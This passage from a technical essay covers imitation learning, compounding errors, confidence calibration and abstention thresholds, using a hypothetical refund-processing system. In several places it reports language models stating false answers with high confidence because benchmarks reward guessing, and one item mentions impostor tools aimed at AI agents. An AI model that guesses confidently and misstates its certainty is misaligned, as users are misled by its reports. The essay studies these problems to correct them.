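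Suppose the company has 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is exactly right, and picks one that matches every action in 2,000 recorded refunds. A policy that would differ from the clerks at one or more steps in over 0.5% of refunds has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of matching all 2,000. Even with 1,000 such policies, the chance that any of them matches is below 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that its chosen policy will depart from the clerks' actions in at most 0.5% of new refunds. This limit is the same whether a refund takes twenty steps or two hundred.

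This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which starts from a known per-step error rate. The older analysis combined two worst cases that cannot occur together for a policy that matches all n demonstrations. Such a policy can have a per-step error rate as high as about log |Π| / n, but only if its errors cluster in a few chains. A per-step error rate of ε gives a whole-chain error rate near εH only if the errors are spread over many chains.

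The logarithmic loss matters most when learning is imperfect. If training with this objective stops slightly short of the best fit, the extra loss does not grow with the horizon H, whereas the same kind of shortfall can cause H times as much extra loss when the learner counts mismatched actions instead.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with horizons from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and BeamRider, an Atari game where the player shoots enemies. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average score was the same at every horizon. As the horizon grew, the imitator's shortfall stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more data. With this scaling, a constant shortfall is a constant share of the expert's score, so the loss measured in steps could still grow in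 proportion to the horizon.

In both tests, the imitator had the same kind of network as the expert, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly. In another task, a small language model had to close strings of brackets in the right order, and its shortfall did grow as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, since longer strings require a more complex policy.

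A refund desk would only partly meet the conditions, because clerks differ and the same clerk may handle identical cases differently. When the expert is inconsistent like this, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. If every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss to a fixed number of steps' worth of reward can grow with H². Recoverability can reduce this to growth in proportion to H.

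The imitator may also be unable to do everything the expert does, like the refund software that could not phone the courier. Some error then remains however many demonstrations it has, and the factor of H can return. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, argue that such a learner must interact with its environment because it is bound to make some mistakes.

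DAgger can also help for reasons unrelated to the length of the chain. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to predict but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. Behaviour cloning needs many demonstrations to learn the first action, while DAgger can learn the correction instead.

### When asking the expert does not help

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies how well any learner can do in the worst case on tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, where the right action may depend on both the state and the step number. On some of these tasks, every learner given N demonstrations loses at least about |S|H²/N. The limit still applies if the learner can act for N episodes and ask the expert what to do in each state it visits.

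This is because a learner doesn't know what the expert would do in states it never visited, or where each action there would lead. In the worst tasks, a wrong choice in such a state ruins the rest of the chain. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, so DAgger cannot improve on it across all tasks.

DAgger's linear guarantee still holds when the learner can recover from a mistake with little added loss, which it cannot do in these worst-case tasks. Foster and colleagues' linear rate for behaviour cloning also still holds, because it assumes that the steps share parameters, whereas here the learner has to learn a separate rule for each step, as in the right-hand column of the table.

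A learner can reduce its worst-case loss if it knows the probability of each next state after every action. When the expert is also deterministic, a method from Rajaraman and colleagues limits the loss to at most about |S|H^(3/2)/N. Over 100 steps, the factor that depends on H falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The method copies the expert in recorded states. In other states, it chooses actions that keep the overall pattern of behaviour close to the expert's. A company could get some of this benefit from a realistic simulator of its order system, although customers would be harder to simulate.

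### Steering and other continuous actions

All these bounds count an action as either matching the expert's or not. That works for a choice between paying and refusing, but not for a steering angle. An imitator will almost never choose exactly the expert's angle, so its error rate is effectively 100% even if it is always within a hundredth of a degree. A bound for actions like steering should instead measure how large each error is and whether it grows.

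Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H, even when the effect of a small push dies away both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. The result applies to "simple" imitators, whose average action varies smoothly with the current state and for which any randomness is the same in every state. On some tasks, every learner restricted to such policies has an error that grows at least as fast as 1.05^H until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130, and over 200 steps about 17,000.

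One wrong action makes the next more likely because the learner lacks information about how to correct a mistake. Someone who learns to steer a boat only from a record of the helmsman's hand movements on a perfect course can't tell whether the boat has a wheel or a tiller. The same hand movement turns the boat in opposite directions with the two, so when the boat drifts, the right correction for one makes the drift worse with the other.

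Simchowitz and colleagues give a one-dimensional version. Let x be the distance off course and a the imitator's correction, with

$$x_{t+1}=\pm\rho\,x_t+a_t$$

The number ρ is greater than 1, and the learner doesn't know whether the sign is plus or minus. If ρ = 1.05, a correction of −1.05x removes the error at once when the sign is plus, but multiplies it by 2.1 at every step when the sign is minus. No fixed multiple of x corrects the error for both signs.

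The system in this version drifts away when left alone, but the full proof uses two systems that settle by themselves and look identical along the expert's path. A smooth policy that copies the expert along that path must make one of them unstable. In a simulated example, the imitator's error on held-out expert data fell throughout training while its error in use rose. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies.

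The result is worse if the system can be unstable without control. On some tasks, the error of any learner that has only the expert's demonstrations grows as 2^H up to a ceiling, even if the learner has memory or a more elaborate policy. But Simchowitz and colleagues also show that behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

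These theorems show that hard tasks exist, but many continuous tasks may be easier. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and policies trained by imitation on it did not get worse with longer horizons.

### Two remedies for continuous actions

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains when two techniques already used in robotics can prevent the exponential growth. In action chunking, the imitator chooses several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the new state in between. This gives a faulty imitator fewer chances to react to its own errors and amplify them. If the system settles by itself, the effect of an earlier error fades during the chunk. With long enough chunks, the total error is then at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's data, whatever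 the horizon.

Chunking works only if the imitator carries out the whole chunk of actions. In a simulated tool-hanging task, success depended much more on how many actions the robot carried out in a row than on how many it predicted. Chunking failed badly in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task in which the system doesn't settle by itself. Chunking also limits calibrated abstention, because an imitator that doesn't look at the state during a chunk has no new information for deciding whether to abstain.

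The other technique is to disturb some of the demonstrations. Random noise alters the expert's chosen action before it takes effect, but the record keeps the original choice. The expert then has to correct the drift, which gives the imitator examples of recovery. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limits the growth of error to a linear factor in the horizon, even if the system is unstable without control. Their proof assumes that the expert can stabilise the system and that the system and policies are smooth.

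In HalfCheetah, a single round of disturbed demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger. The records must contain the intended actions, because training on the disturbed actions gave very poor results. Keeping some undisturbed demonstrations also helped the imitator learn the normal path accurately.

The theorem doesn't cover a refund desk, where most actions are discrete. But the company could still use the idea by planting mistakes, such as a misread delivery date, in practice cases and recording how clerks correct them.

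The growth rates in this literature differ because the theorems make different assumptions.

| Result | Main assumptions | Growth of the loss with horizon H |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Known error rate in the expert's contexts, no recovery | H² |
| Ross and colleagues | Expert labels the imitator's contexts, one mistake costs at most u | uH |
| Foster and colleagues | Deterministic expert that the learner can represent, shared parameters | None if total reward is fixed, H if every step has a reward |
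| Rajaraman and colleagues | Separate rules for each step, worst-case task | H², even with questions to the expert |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, stable system, simple policy, worst-case task | Exponential, up to a ceiling |
| Zhang and colleagues, chunking | Continuous actions, system settles by itself | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, added noise | Continuous actions, smooth system that the expert can stabilise | H |

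For the refund desk, the company should consider what a mistake at each step would cost. It might accept linear growth for steps that a clerk can easily correct. For payments, it should assume that a mistake can cost as much as the rest of the chain, or more.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

An imitator's own actions can also mislead it, even in contexts that look familiar. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of her choices correctly learns that whichever box she opens will contain the prize.

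Now the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It correctly picks a box at random, since the expert opened each box half the time. But if it treats its own choice like one made by the expert, who knew which box to open, it will predict a prize with certainty. The true probability is still one half, because the model's choice carries no information about where the prize is.

The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as causal interventions. The model learns from what happens after an action, but doesn't use the action itself as evidence about facts hidden from it. This requires knowing how those facts influenced the expert's choices.

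The same report shows how the mistake can persist over a series of choices. A model imitated an expert who knew which of five slot machines paid best. When the model treated its past choices as evidence, it settled on the wrong machine in two of three runs. In one, it chose the same machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid only five times. The model counted each choice as further evidence that an expert had picked that machine. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines at first and ended up mostly choosing the best one in all three runs.

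Suppose clerks at the refund desk refuse some refunds because of fraud warnings they receive by phone, which never appear in the file. The software copies the pattern and refuses a similar refund when there was no warning. The file now contains a refusal, like the files of real fraud cases, so the software closes the customer's account, as a clerk would have done after a warning.

This is a harder problem for abstention than an unfamiliar context. A test for unusual cases would not flag this file, because the records contain many like it. The software's confidence might be well calibrated on those records, where a refusal usually meant that a clerk had a reason. That confidence becomes unreliable only when the software made the refusal itself. Language models face a similar risk with their own earlier words.

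The problem disappears if the context contains everything the expert used to choose, because her action then reveals nothing more about hidden facts. Ought's small workspaces have this advantage because the person and the software see the same page. A refund company could get closer to that by requiring clerks to write down every phone call that affects a decision.

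## When a confidence score is good enough to act on

The refund software needs some measure of how likely each proposed action is to be right. The usual choice is a confidence score, a probability that the software either states in words or derives from its internal calculations. Let c be the stated confidence, and let Y be 1 if the action is appropriate and 0 if it is not. The score is calibrated if

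$$P(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p$$

for every probability p that the software states.

A tester can check this by sorting past actions into bins, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and finding the share of right actions in each. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average confidence in the bin. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of actions:

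$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,|a_m-c_m|$$

Here n_m is the number of actions in bin m, a_m is the share of those actions that were right, and c_m is the average confidence in those actions. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the result depends on the number and width of the bins.

The Brier score, the average of (c − Y)², needs no bins, and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If an action has probability p of being right, the expected score is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is lowest when c = p. The Brier score also splits into three parts:

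$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+a(1-a)$$

Group k contains the n_k actions with stated confidence c_k. The share of actions that were right is a_k within group k and a across all groups. Resolution is high when a_k varies widely from one group to another.

### Telling good steps from bad

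In the earlier example of 1,000 refund steps, 900 of the proposed actions were appropriate. Suppose 800 of the steps are routine and 200 are doubtful, and the proposed action is appropriate in 780 of the routine steps and 120 of the doubtful ones. The table compares three confidence scores. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen appropriate action has a higher score than a randomly chosen inappropriate one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

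| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at every step | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| 97.5% at routine steps, 60% at doubtful ones | 0 | 0.068 | 0.83 |
| 99% at routine steps, 80% at doubtful ones | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.83 |

A constant score of 90%, the base rate, is calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between steps, and no correction can fix that because the score never changes. The overconfident software in the last row is more useful. The company can learn from past cases that steps scored 99% are right 97.5% of the time and steps scored 80% are right 60% of the time, and correct the scores accordingly.

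Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is much better for a planning system's probabilities to be calibrated than to be close to 0 or 1. A planner uses probabilities to calculate average rewards, and calibrated ones give the right averages. In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chose between options using census data, and recalibrating its forecasts raised its total reward from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200. Abstention is more demanding because it requires decisions about individual steps.

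### The top of the scale

The error rate of a long chain depends mostly on the actions with the highest scores, since the software takes those. Suppose the software gives a score of 99.9% to actions that are right 99.0% of the time. Even if every action had this score, the expected calibration error (ECE) would be only 0.009. Over 100 independent steps, the company would expect 9.5% of chains to contain a wrong action, but 63% would. For a twenty-step refund, it would expect 2%, but the true figure would be 18%.

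Wide bins can hide miscalibration completely. Suppose the software takes 1,000 actions at 99.9% confidence, of which 990 are right, and 200 at 92%, of which 193 are right. A reliability diagram with ten equal bins puts them all in the 90–100% bin. The stated probabilities imply 1,183 right actions, and 1,183 are right, so the bin shows no calibration error.

The Brier score is also insensitive to errors near certainty. Stating 99.9% for actions that are right 99.0% of the time adds 0.00008 to the score. Stating 60% for actions that are right half the time adds 0.01, over a hundred times as much, even though the software would probably abstain at 60%. The logarithmic loss described earlier responds much more strongly to errors near certainty. With natural logarithms, the same two mistakes add 0.014 and 0.020.

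For long chains, a tester can compare the stated and true error rates directly. Here the stated rate is 0.1% and the true rate is 1%, ten times as high. Measuring rates this low requires checking many actions.

### Copying the expert's confidence

Leo Gao argues in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* that an imitator learns a level of confidence that suits the expert's knowledge instead of its own. In Gao's example, a person with more common sense than the model rarely needs to ask common-sense questions, so the model learns to ask them just as rarely, although it needs the answers more often. When it doesn't ask, it in effect guesses the missing fact and then acts as if it had observed it, and the user gets no warning.

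Conversely, a model that has more information than the expert it copies can produce needless questions. Giving both the same information doesn't fully solve the problem. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the expert will use a calculator too rarely, even though both have the same numbers.

Suppose the refund clerks know from experience which of two warehouses should receive each return, but nothing in the file shows it. They send 60% of these returns to warehouse A and 38% to B, and ask a colleague about the other 2%. An imitator that draws its actions at random in the same proportions will also ask 2% of the time. When it doesn't ask, it will pick the right warehouse only about 53% of the time, even if the clerks are always right.

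However, the imitator's probabilities still show its uncertainty. It gave warehouse A only 60%, so a rule that required 99% would have made it abstain. Gao's argument is strongest for actions drawn at random and for confidence copied in words. If clerks write "certain" in their notes, the software will too. The argument is weaker for the probabilities behind the actions, which can be perfectly calibrated predictions of what a clerk would do.

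*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training tends to calibrate those probabilities. If a model could reduce its logarithmic loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, further training would make that change. The paper reproduces a test in which GPT-4, after this kind of training but before reinforcement learning, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. This counts against Gao's broader claim that behaviour cloning's objective gives no incentive for calibration.

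The incentive can fail in practice, especially when a model is trained repeatedly on the same examples. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that confidence tended to rise with each pass through the training data, often while output quality fell.

Research on teachers with extra information offers Gao mixed support. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes an "imitation gap" in robotics, where copying a better-informed teacher can produce provably poor policies. But *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that a student trained to match such a teacher's probabilities should average over what the teacher might know. This can make the student less certain, as with the 60% for warehouse A.

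Another training method, on-policy distillation, usually pushes confidence up. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model with extra information, such as the correct solution, scores each token. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the student learns the teacher's certainty without the information that justifies it. After one version of this training, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence on science questions rose from 90% to 97%, and its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%. The gap between confidence and accuracy, already 59 percentage points before distillation, shrank to 48.

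One comment on Gao's post cites *Shaking the foundations*, the report on systems that mistake their own actions for evidence. That mistake makes Gao's argument more serious for chains of decisions. Once the software has guessed warehouse A, the file looks as if a clerk knew that A was right, so a well-calibrated confidence of 60% at one step can lead to an unjustified 99% at the next.

The other cites *Against mimicry*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that describes the same problem the refund software had when it could not phone the courier. If a robot can stack blocks, but only more slowly than the expert it copies, then by several natural measures of similarity its best imitation is to fail every time. Perfectly calibrated predictions of the expert's actions wouldn't help, because the right action for the robot is one the expert never takes.

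### When the cases change

Scores calibrated on last year's cases may be wrong for this year's. Suppose a wave of fraud reduces the share of appropriate proposals from 90% to 80%, which lowers the overall odds that a proposal is appropriate from 9:1 to 4:1. Before the change, an action with a score of 97.5% had 39:1 odds of being right. If scores are distributed as before within both the appropriate and the inappropriate proposals, those odds fall in the same proportion, to about 17:1. The action is now right about 94.5% of the time, so its error rate has more than doubled, from 2.5% to about 5.5%.

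*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that methods exist to correct for this kind of change, called label shift. The company could reverse the calculation if it knew the new share. Unfamiliar cases are harder to correct for. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model may get "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" wrong because such questions are rare in its training data. The imitator's own mistakes can also lead it to unfamiliar cases.

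### Rewards for guessing

Gao hoped that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, would improve calibration, since an overconfident agent should earn less. Whether it does earn less depends on the reward for abstaining. Suppose the company gives the software one point for a right action and nothing for a wrong one or an abstention. Acting on all 1,000 refund steps earns 900 points, while abstaining on the 200 doubtful ones earns 780, so the software scores highest by always guessing.

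Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive in the tests that developers use to compare language models. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some target t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and an abstention earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

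$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong action costs 9 points. Acting on every refund step then earns nothing overall, while abstaining on the doubtful ones earns 600 points. With a target of 99.9%, a wrong action costs 999 points, and even acting only on the routine steps loses 19,200.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 points, equivalent to a target of 80%, to score existing products that answer questions from documents. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of Kalai and colleagues' rule in training, but cautions that the incentive doesn't ensure that a model estimates its chance of success accurately.

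People who rate answers may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that they often prefer confident answers, and that reward models trained on their ratings learn the same preference.

Several comparisons suggest that post-training harms calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than their base models. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), ECE rose from 0.13 for the base model Pythia-7b to 0.36 for Dolly-v2-7b, its instruction-trained version. But Pythia's accuracy was only 25%, about the same as random guessing, and its probabilities were close to uniform, so much of its good calibration may be the kind that comes from always stating the base rate.

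*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model in three ways on the same maths problems and tested how well its token probabilities separated good results from bad. Reinforcement learning gave the worst signal before the model began reasoning and the best after it had finished. Beforehand, the model's confidence predicted whether it would solve a problem with an average AUROC of 0.32, compared with 0.59 for the original model. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the model tended to be more confident about problems it would fail. Afterwards, a vote among the most confident tenth of its answers was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all its answers. A score that helps to choose between finished answers may therefore mislead software that has to decide whether to start.

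### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling is a standard way to correct a confidence score after training. For a choice between two outcomes, it divides the logarithm of the odds by a number T, chosen to fit past results. With T = 1.5, a score of 99.9% becomes 99.0%, which is the correction needed in the earlier example. But the same T turns 80% into 72%, even if 80% was already right, so a single T can't correct both scores if they need different values of T.

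The method also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't help the software separate good actions from bad ones. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) measured this with agents that used tools to answer questions. The table shows results for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and HLE, a particularly hard set of questions on many subjects.

| Confidence score | ECE on GPQA | AUROC on GPQA | ECE on HLE | AUROC on HLE |
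|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token probabilities at the last step | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| Calibrator using the whole run | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

Temperature scaling reduced ECE on GPQA by two thirds and left AUROC almost unchanged. It reduced ECE less on HLE, perhaps because it can only move a score towards 50%, and the agent's chance of success on such hard questions was probably well below that.

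An ensemble, another older remedy, can add information. The designer trains several models from different random starting points and compares their answers. If they all give an action a 50% probability, the case itself may be ambiguous. If half give it 95% and half give it 5%, the average is the same, but the disagreement suggests that the models lack knowledge. A deployed language model is normally a single network, so designers have to approximate an ensemble, for example by training several small add-ons to it. Models trained on the same records can also share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

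### Confidence over a whole run

The calibrator in the last row of the table selects from 48 features of an agent's complete run, such as how its token probabilities change between steps and how uncertain it is at the start and end. It then uses logistic regression to estimate the chance of success from the selected features. On GPQA, it improved both calibration and AUROC. On HLE, it almost eliminated the calibration error but separated successes from failures only slightly better than the agent's own stated confidence.

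The performance of Zhang and colleagues' calibrator also depended on the tasks they used to train it. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, did well on other factual questions, but its ECE on GPQA was 0.304, three times that of a calibrator trained on GPQA itself. One trained on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.504 on HLE, although its AUROC was no worse. A calibrator trained on seven sets of questions had an ECE of 0.118 on an eighth set it had not seen, better than the 0.142 of a calibrator trained directly on that set. For the refund desk, a score based on the complete run would arrive after the payment, so it would be more useful for choosing which finished cases to review.

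A system could instead multiply the confidence scores of its steps so far to estimate the chance that all of them are correct. Lin and colleagues tried this on chains of four independent questions. The ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors at different steps were measurably related, overconfidence at single steps contributed about ten times as much to the overestimate as that relationship did.

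They also asked agents to estimate at every step the chance that the final result would be right. On 300 questions that required several searches, Qwen2.5-32B's estimate was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. The overall expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.125 did not reflect this shift. Fitting one correction curve to all the steps reduced the ECE to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at later steps almost unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer and more accurate model, was overconfident at every step and had an ECE of 0.248 on the same questions.

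A correction can also make confidence scores well calibrated by removing the information that separates successful runs from failing ones. On simulated household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B tended to be more confident in runs that would fail, with an AUROC of 0.29. Lin and colleagues fitted a curve that could adjust the model's scores but not reverse their order. The curve became almost flat, so the corrected score was nearly the same at every step. ECE fell below 0.001, but AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance. A forecast based only on the number of steps taken so far reached an AUROC of 0.77, because failing runs tended to last longer.

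*The Illusion of Certainty* proposes a method that addresses Gao's objection. The student attempts each training question several times, and a checker measures the share of correct answers. The student then learns to state that share as its confidence, while still learning its reasoning from the better-informed teacher. On tool-use tasks, this took Qwen3-8B from about 32 percentage points overconfident to slightly underconfident. Another model, Olmo-3-7B, was still 11 to 17 points overconfident. With ten attempts per question, each target is a multiple of 10%, so the student could learn the difference between 99% and 99.9% only from averages over many similar questions.

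*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent to state its confidence at every step and scores each statement against the final result with a proper scoring rule. This gave even a weak agent a reliable early signal of whether it would succeed. But the signal is about the whole run, not the current action. At the refund desk, a low score could mean that the software is about to pay the wrong person or that it misread a date fifteen steps earlier, and a clerk would have to find out which.

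## Setting the threshold for a whole chain

Once the refund software has a usable confidence score, the company has to decide how high the score must be before the software acts. C. K. Chow answered this for single decisions in 1970. Suppose a wrong action costs L, an abstention costs c and a right action costs nothing. If the action is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p)L on average, which is less than c when

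$$p > 1-\frac{c}{L}$$

If a wrong action costs £100 and a clerk's time for one step costs £1, the software should act only above 99%.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) uses a more general ratio, in which a right action can also have a cost. The top of the ratio is the loss from abstaining minus that cost, and the bottom is the loss from a wrong action minus the same cost. The software should abstain when its chance of error exceeds this ratio. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, with its confidence target t, is a special case.

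Chow's rule only needs probability estimates accurate enough to put each action on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a threshold of 0.8, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

Each further cut in errors requires more abstentions than the last. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) shows that the number of errors prevented per extra abstention equals the chance of error at which the system starts to abstain. If the system abstains above a 30% chance of error, lowering that threshold slightly prevents about three errors for every ten extra abstentions. At a threshold of 1%, preventing one more error takes a hundred extra abstentions.

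### Counting the later steps

In a chain, the loss from a mistake includes the harm it does to later steps. Chow's rule can account for this because, as *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states it, the rule works for any kind of loss. Under the rule, the model abstains when the expected loss reaches c.

Let J_right be the expected cost of the rest of the chain after a right action, and J_wrong the expected cost after a wrong one, including the immediate damage. If the clerk who takes over always gets the step right, abstaining costs c + J_right. Acting costs pJ_right + (1 − p)J_wrong. Acting is cheaper when

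$$p > 1-\frac{c}{J_{\text{wrong}}-J_{\text{right}}}$$

So L is the difference the mistake makes to everything that follows. In the table, a clerk's help costs £1 and each spoiled step costs £5.

| Possible mistake | L | Act only above |
|---|---|---|
| At step 1, spoiling all twenty steps | £100 | 99% |
| At step 11, spoiling the last ten | £50 | 98% |
| At step 20, spoiling only that step | £5 | 80% |
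| A needless photograph request that costs £2 to put right | £2 | 50% |
| A £500 payment that the company cannot recover | £500 | 99.8% |

When a mistake can't be undone, the threshold is highest early in the chain, because an early mistake can spoil more of the steps that follow. The threshold hardly depends on the step if a clerk can easily correct the mistake. The cost of abstaining, c, can also vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which c depends on the case. A clerk who takes over at step fifteen may have to read all the earlier steps, which raises c and lowers the threshold.

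If a case has probably gone wrong already, another mistake can do less further harm, so L falls and the software acts more freely. The company can avoid this by including the option of handing the whole case to a clerk when it calculates L. L is then high again, because a further mistake could ruin a case that a clerk might still rescue.

### Dividing an error budget

A company that doesn't know what its mistakes cost can instead set a limit on selective risk and maximise coverage within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces this approach to Pietraszek in 2005. For a chain, the company can divide its error budget δ among the steps, giving each step i a share δ_i. By the union bound, the whole-chain error rate is at most δ if each step's error rate is at most δ_i.

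*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) calls this risk allocation and credits the idea to Ono and Williams (2008). The risk budget is limited, so the planner should allocate it where taking risk brings the most benefit.

Suppose the company accepts a 1% whole-chain error rate for a twenty-step refund. Eighteen steps are routine, each with a 0.02% error rate even if the software always acts. At each of the other two, the software's action is 99.9% likely to be right in half of all refunds, 99% likely in a quarter and 80% likely in the remaining quarter.

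| Division of the 1% budget | Share of each routine step | Share of each doubtful step | Abstentions per refund | Expected wrong actions per 100 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| Uneven | 0.02% | 0.32% | 0.5 | 0.96 |

With an even division, the routine steps leave more than half of their shares unused. At each doubtful step, the software can act only on the 99.9% group without exceeding the step's share, so it abstains half the time. Moving the unused budget to the doubtful steps lets the software act on the 99% group as well, which halves the number of abstentions.

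If all abstentions are equally undesirable, the best way to divide the budget is to use the same probability threshold at every step. An extra abstention at that threshold then prevents the same number of errors at any step, so moving budget between steps doesn't help. In the example, a threshold of 99% at every step produces the uneven division.

*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) found a similar waste in a control problem with a 3% limit on failure. Dividing the allowed risk evenly over time steps gave a true failure rate far below the limit, while optimising the division brought the rate very close to it.

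A system can also use its budget step by step. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), an agent estimates how much harm the rare bad outcomes of its next step could cause and compares the estimate with its remaining budget. It takes the step if the estimate is below or equal to the budget, but stops afterward if the two are equal. If the estimate is above the budget, it looks for another action and checks that one. At the refund desk, early steps could use up the budget before the payment, so the company might reserve part of it for that step.

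The union bound can leave part of the error budget unused when errors tend to occur in the same chains, because fewer chains are then affected. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) analyses how much a company can gain by accounting for this overlap. To claim the gain, the company has to check several steps of the same cases together, and below a certain sample size it cannot prove any gain.

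### Wrong and acted, or wrong given that it acted

The budget limits the per-step error rate, which is a joint probability, whereas selective risk is conditional on acting. A limit on the joint probability is weaker:

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{acted})=\frac{P(\text{wrong and acted})}{P(\text{acted})}\le\frac{\delta}{\text{coverage}}$$

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for a system that protects AI agents from impostor tools, which copy a trusted tool's description but behave differently. ProbeID sends test inputs to each candidate and compares the replies with a trusted record. It abstains if no candidate matches or if two match about equally well.

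ProbeID's theorem guarantees that the probability of it choosing a tool and being wrong is at most δ, provided that the real tool is among the candidates and differs enough from the impostors. In one test with δ = 5%, ProbeID made a choice in 78% of checks, so the guarantee allowed up to 6.4% of its choices to be wrong, although none were. If it had chosen in only 10% of checks, the guarantee would have allowed up to half of its choices to be wrong.

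The joint probability of acting and being wrong is the right measure for the whole-chain error rate, because the per-step rates add up. But a manager who reads only the cases the software handled will see its selective risk, which is the error rate among those cases. For a fixed joint limit, halving coverage doubles the implied limit on selective risk, even if the extra abstentions mostly removed errors.

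*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) applies the distinction to a series of language models, each of which either answers a query or passes it on. A model that answers 5% of all queries and gets a tenth of those wrong adds 0.5 percentage points to the system's error rate. Since each query gets at most one answer, the models' contributions add up exactly to the system's error rate, so the designer can divide the allowed error rate among the models.

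### Confidence bounds from past cases

The company can test a threshold on past cases that it kept out of training. It counts the errors the software would have made and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. With no errors in n actions, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, so the company needs about 6,000 actions without an error to show that the error rate is below 0.05%.

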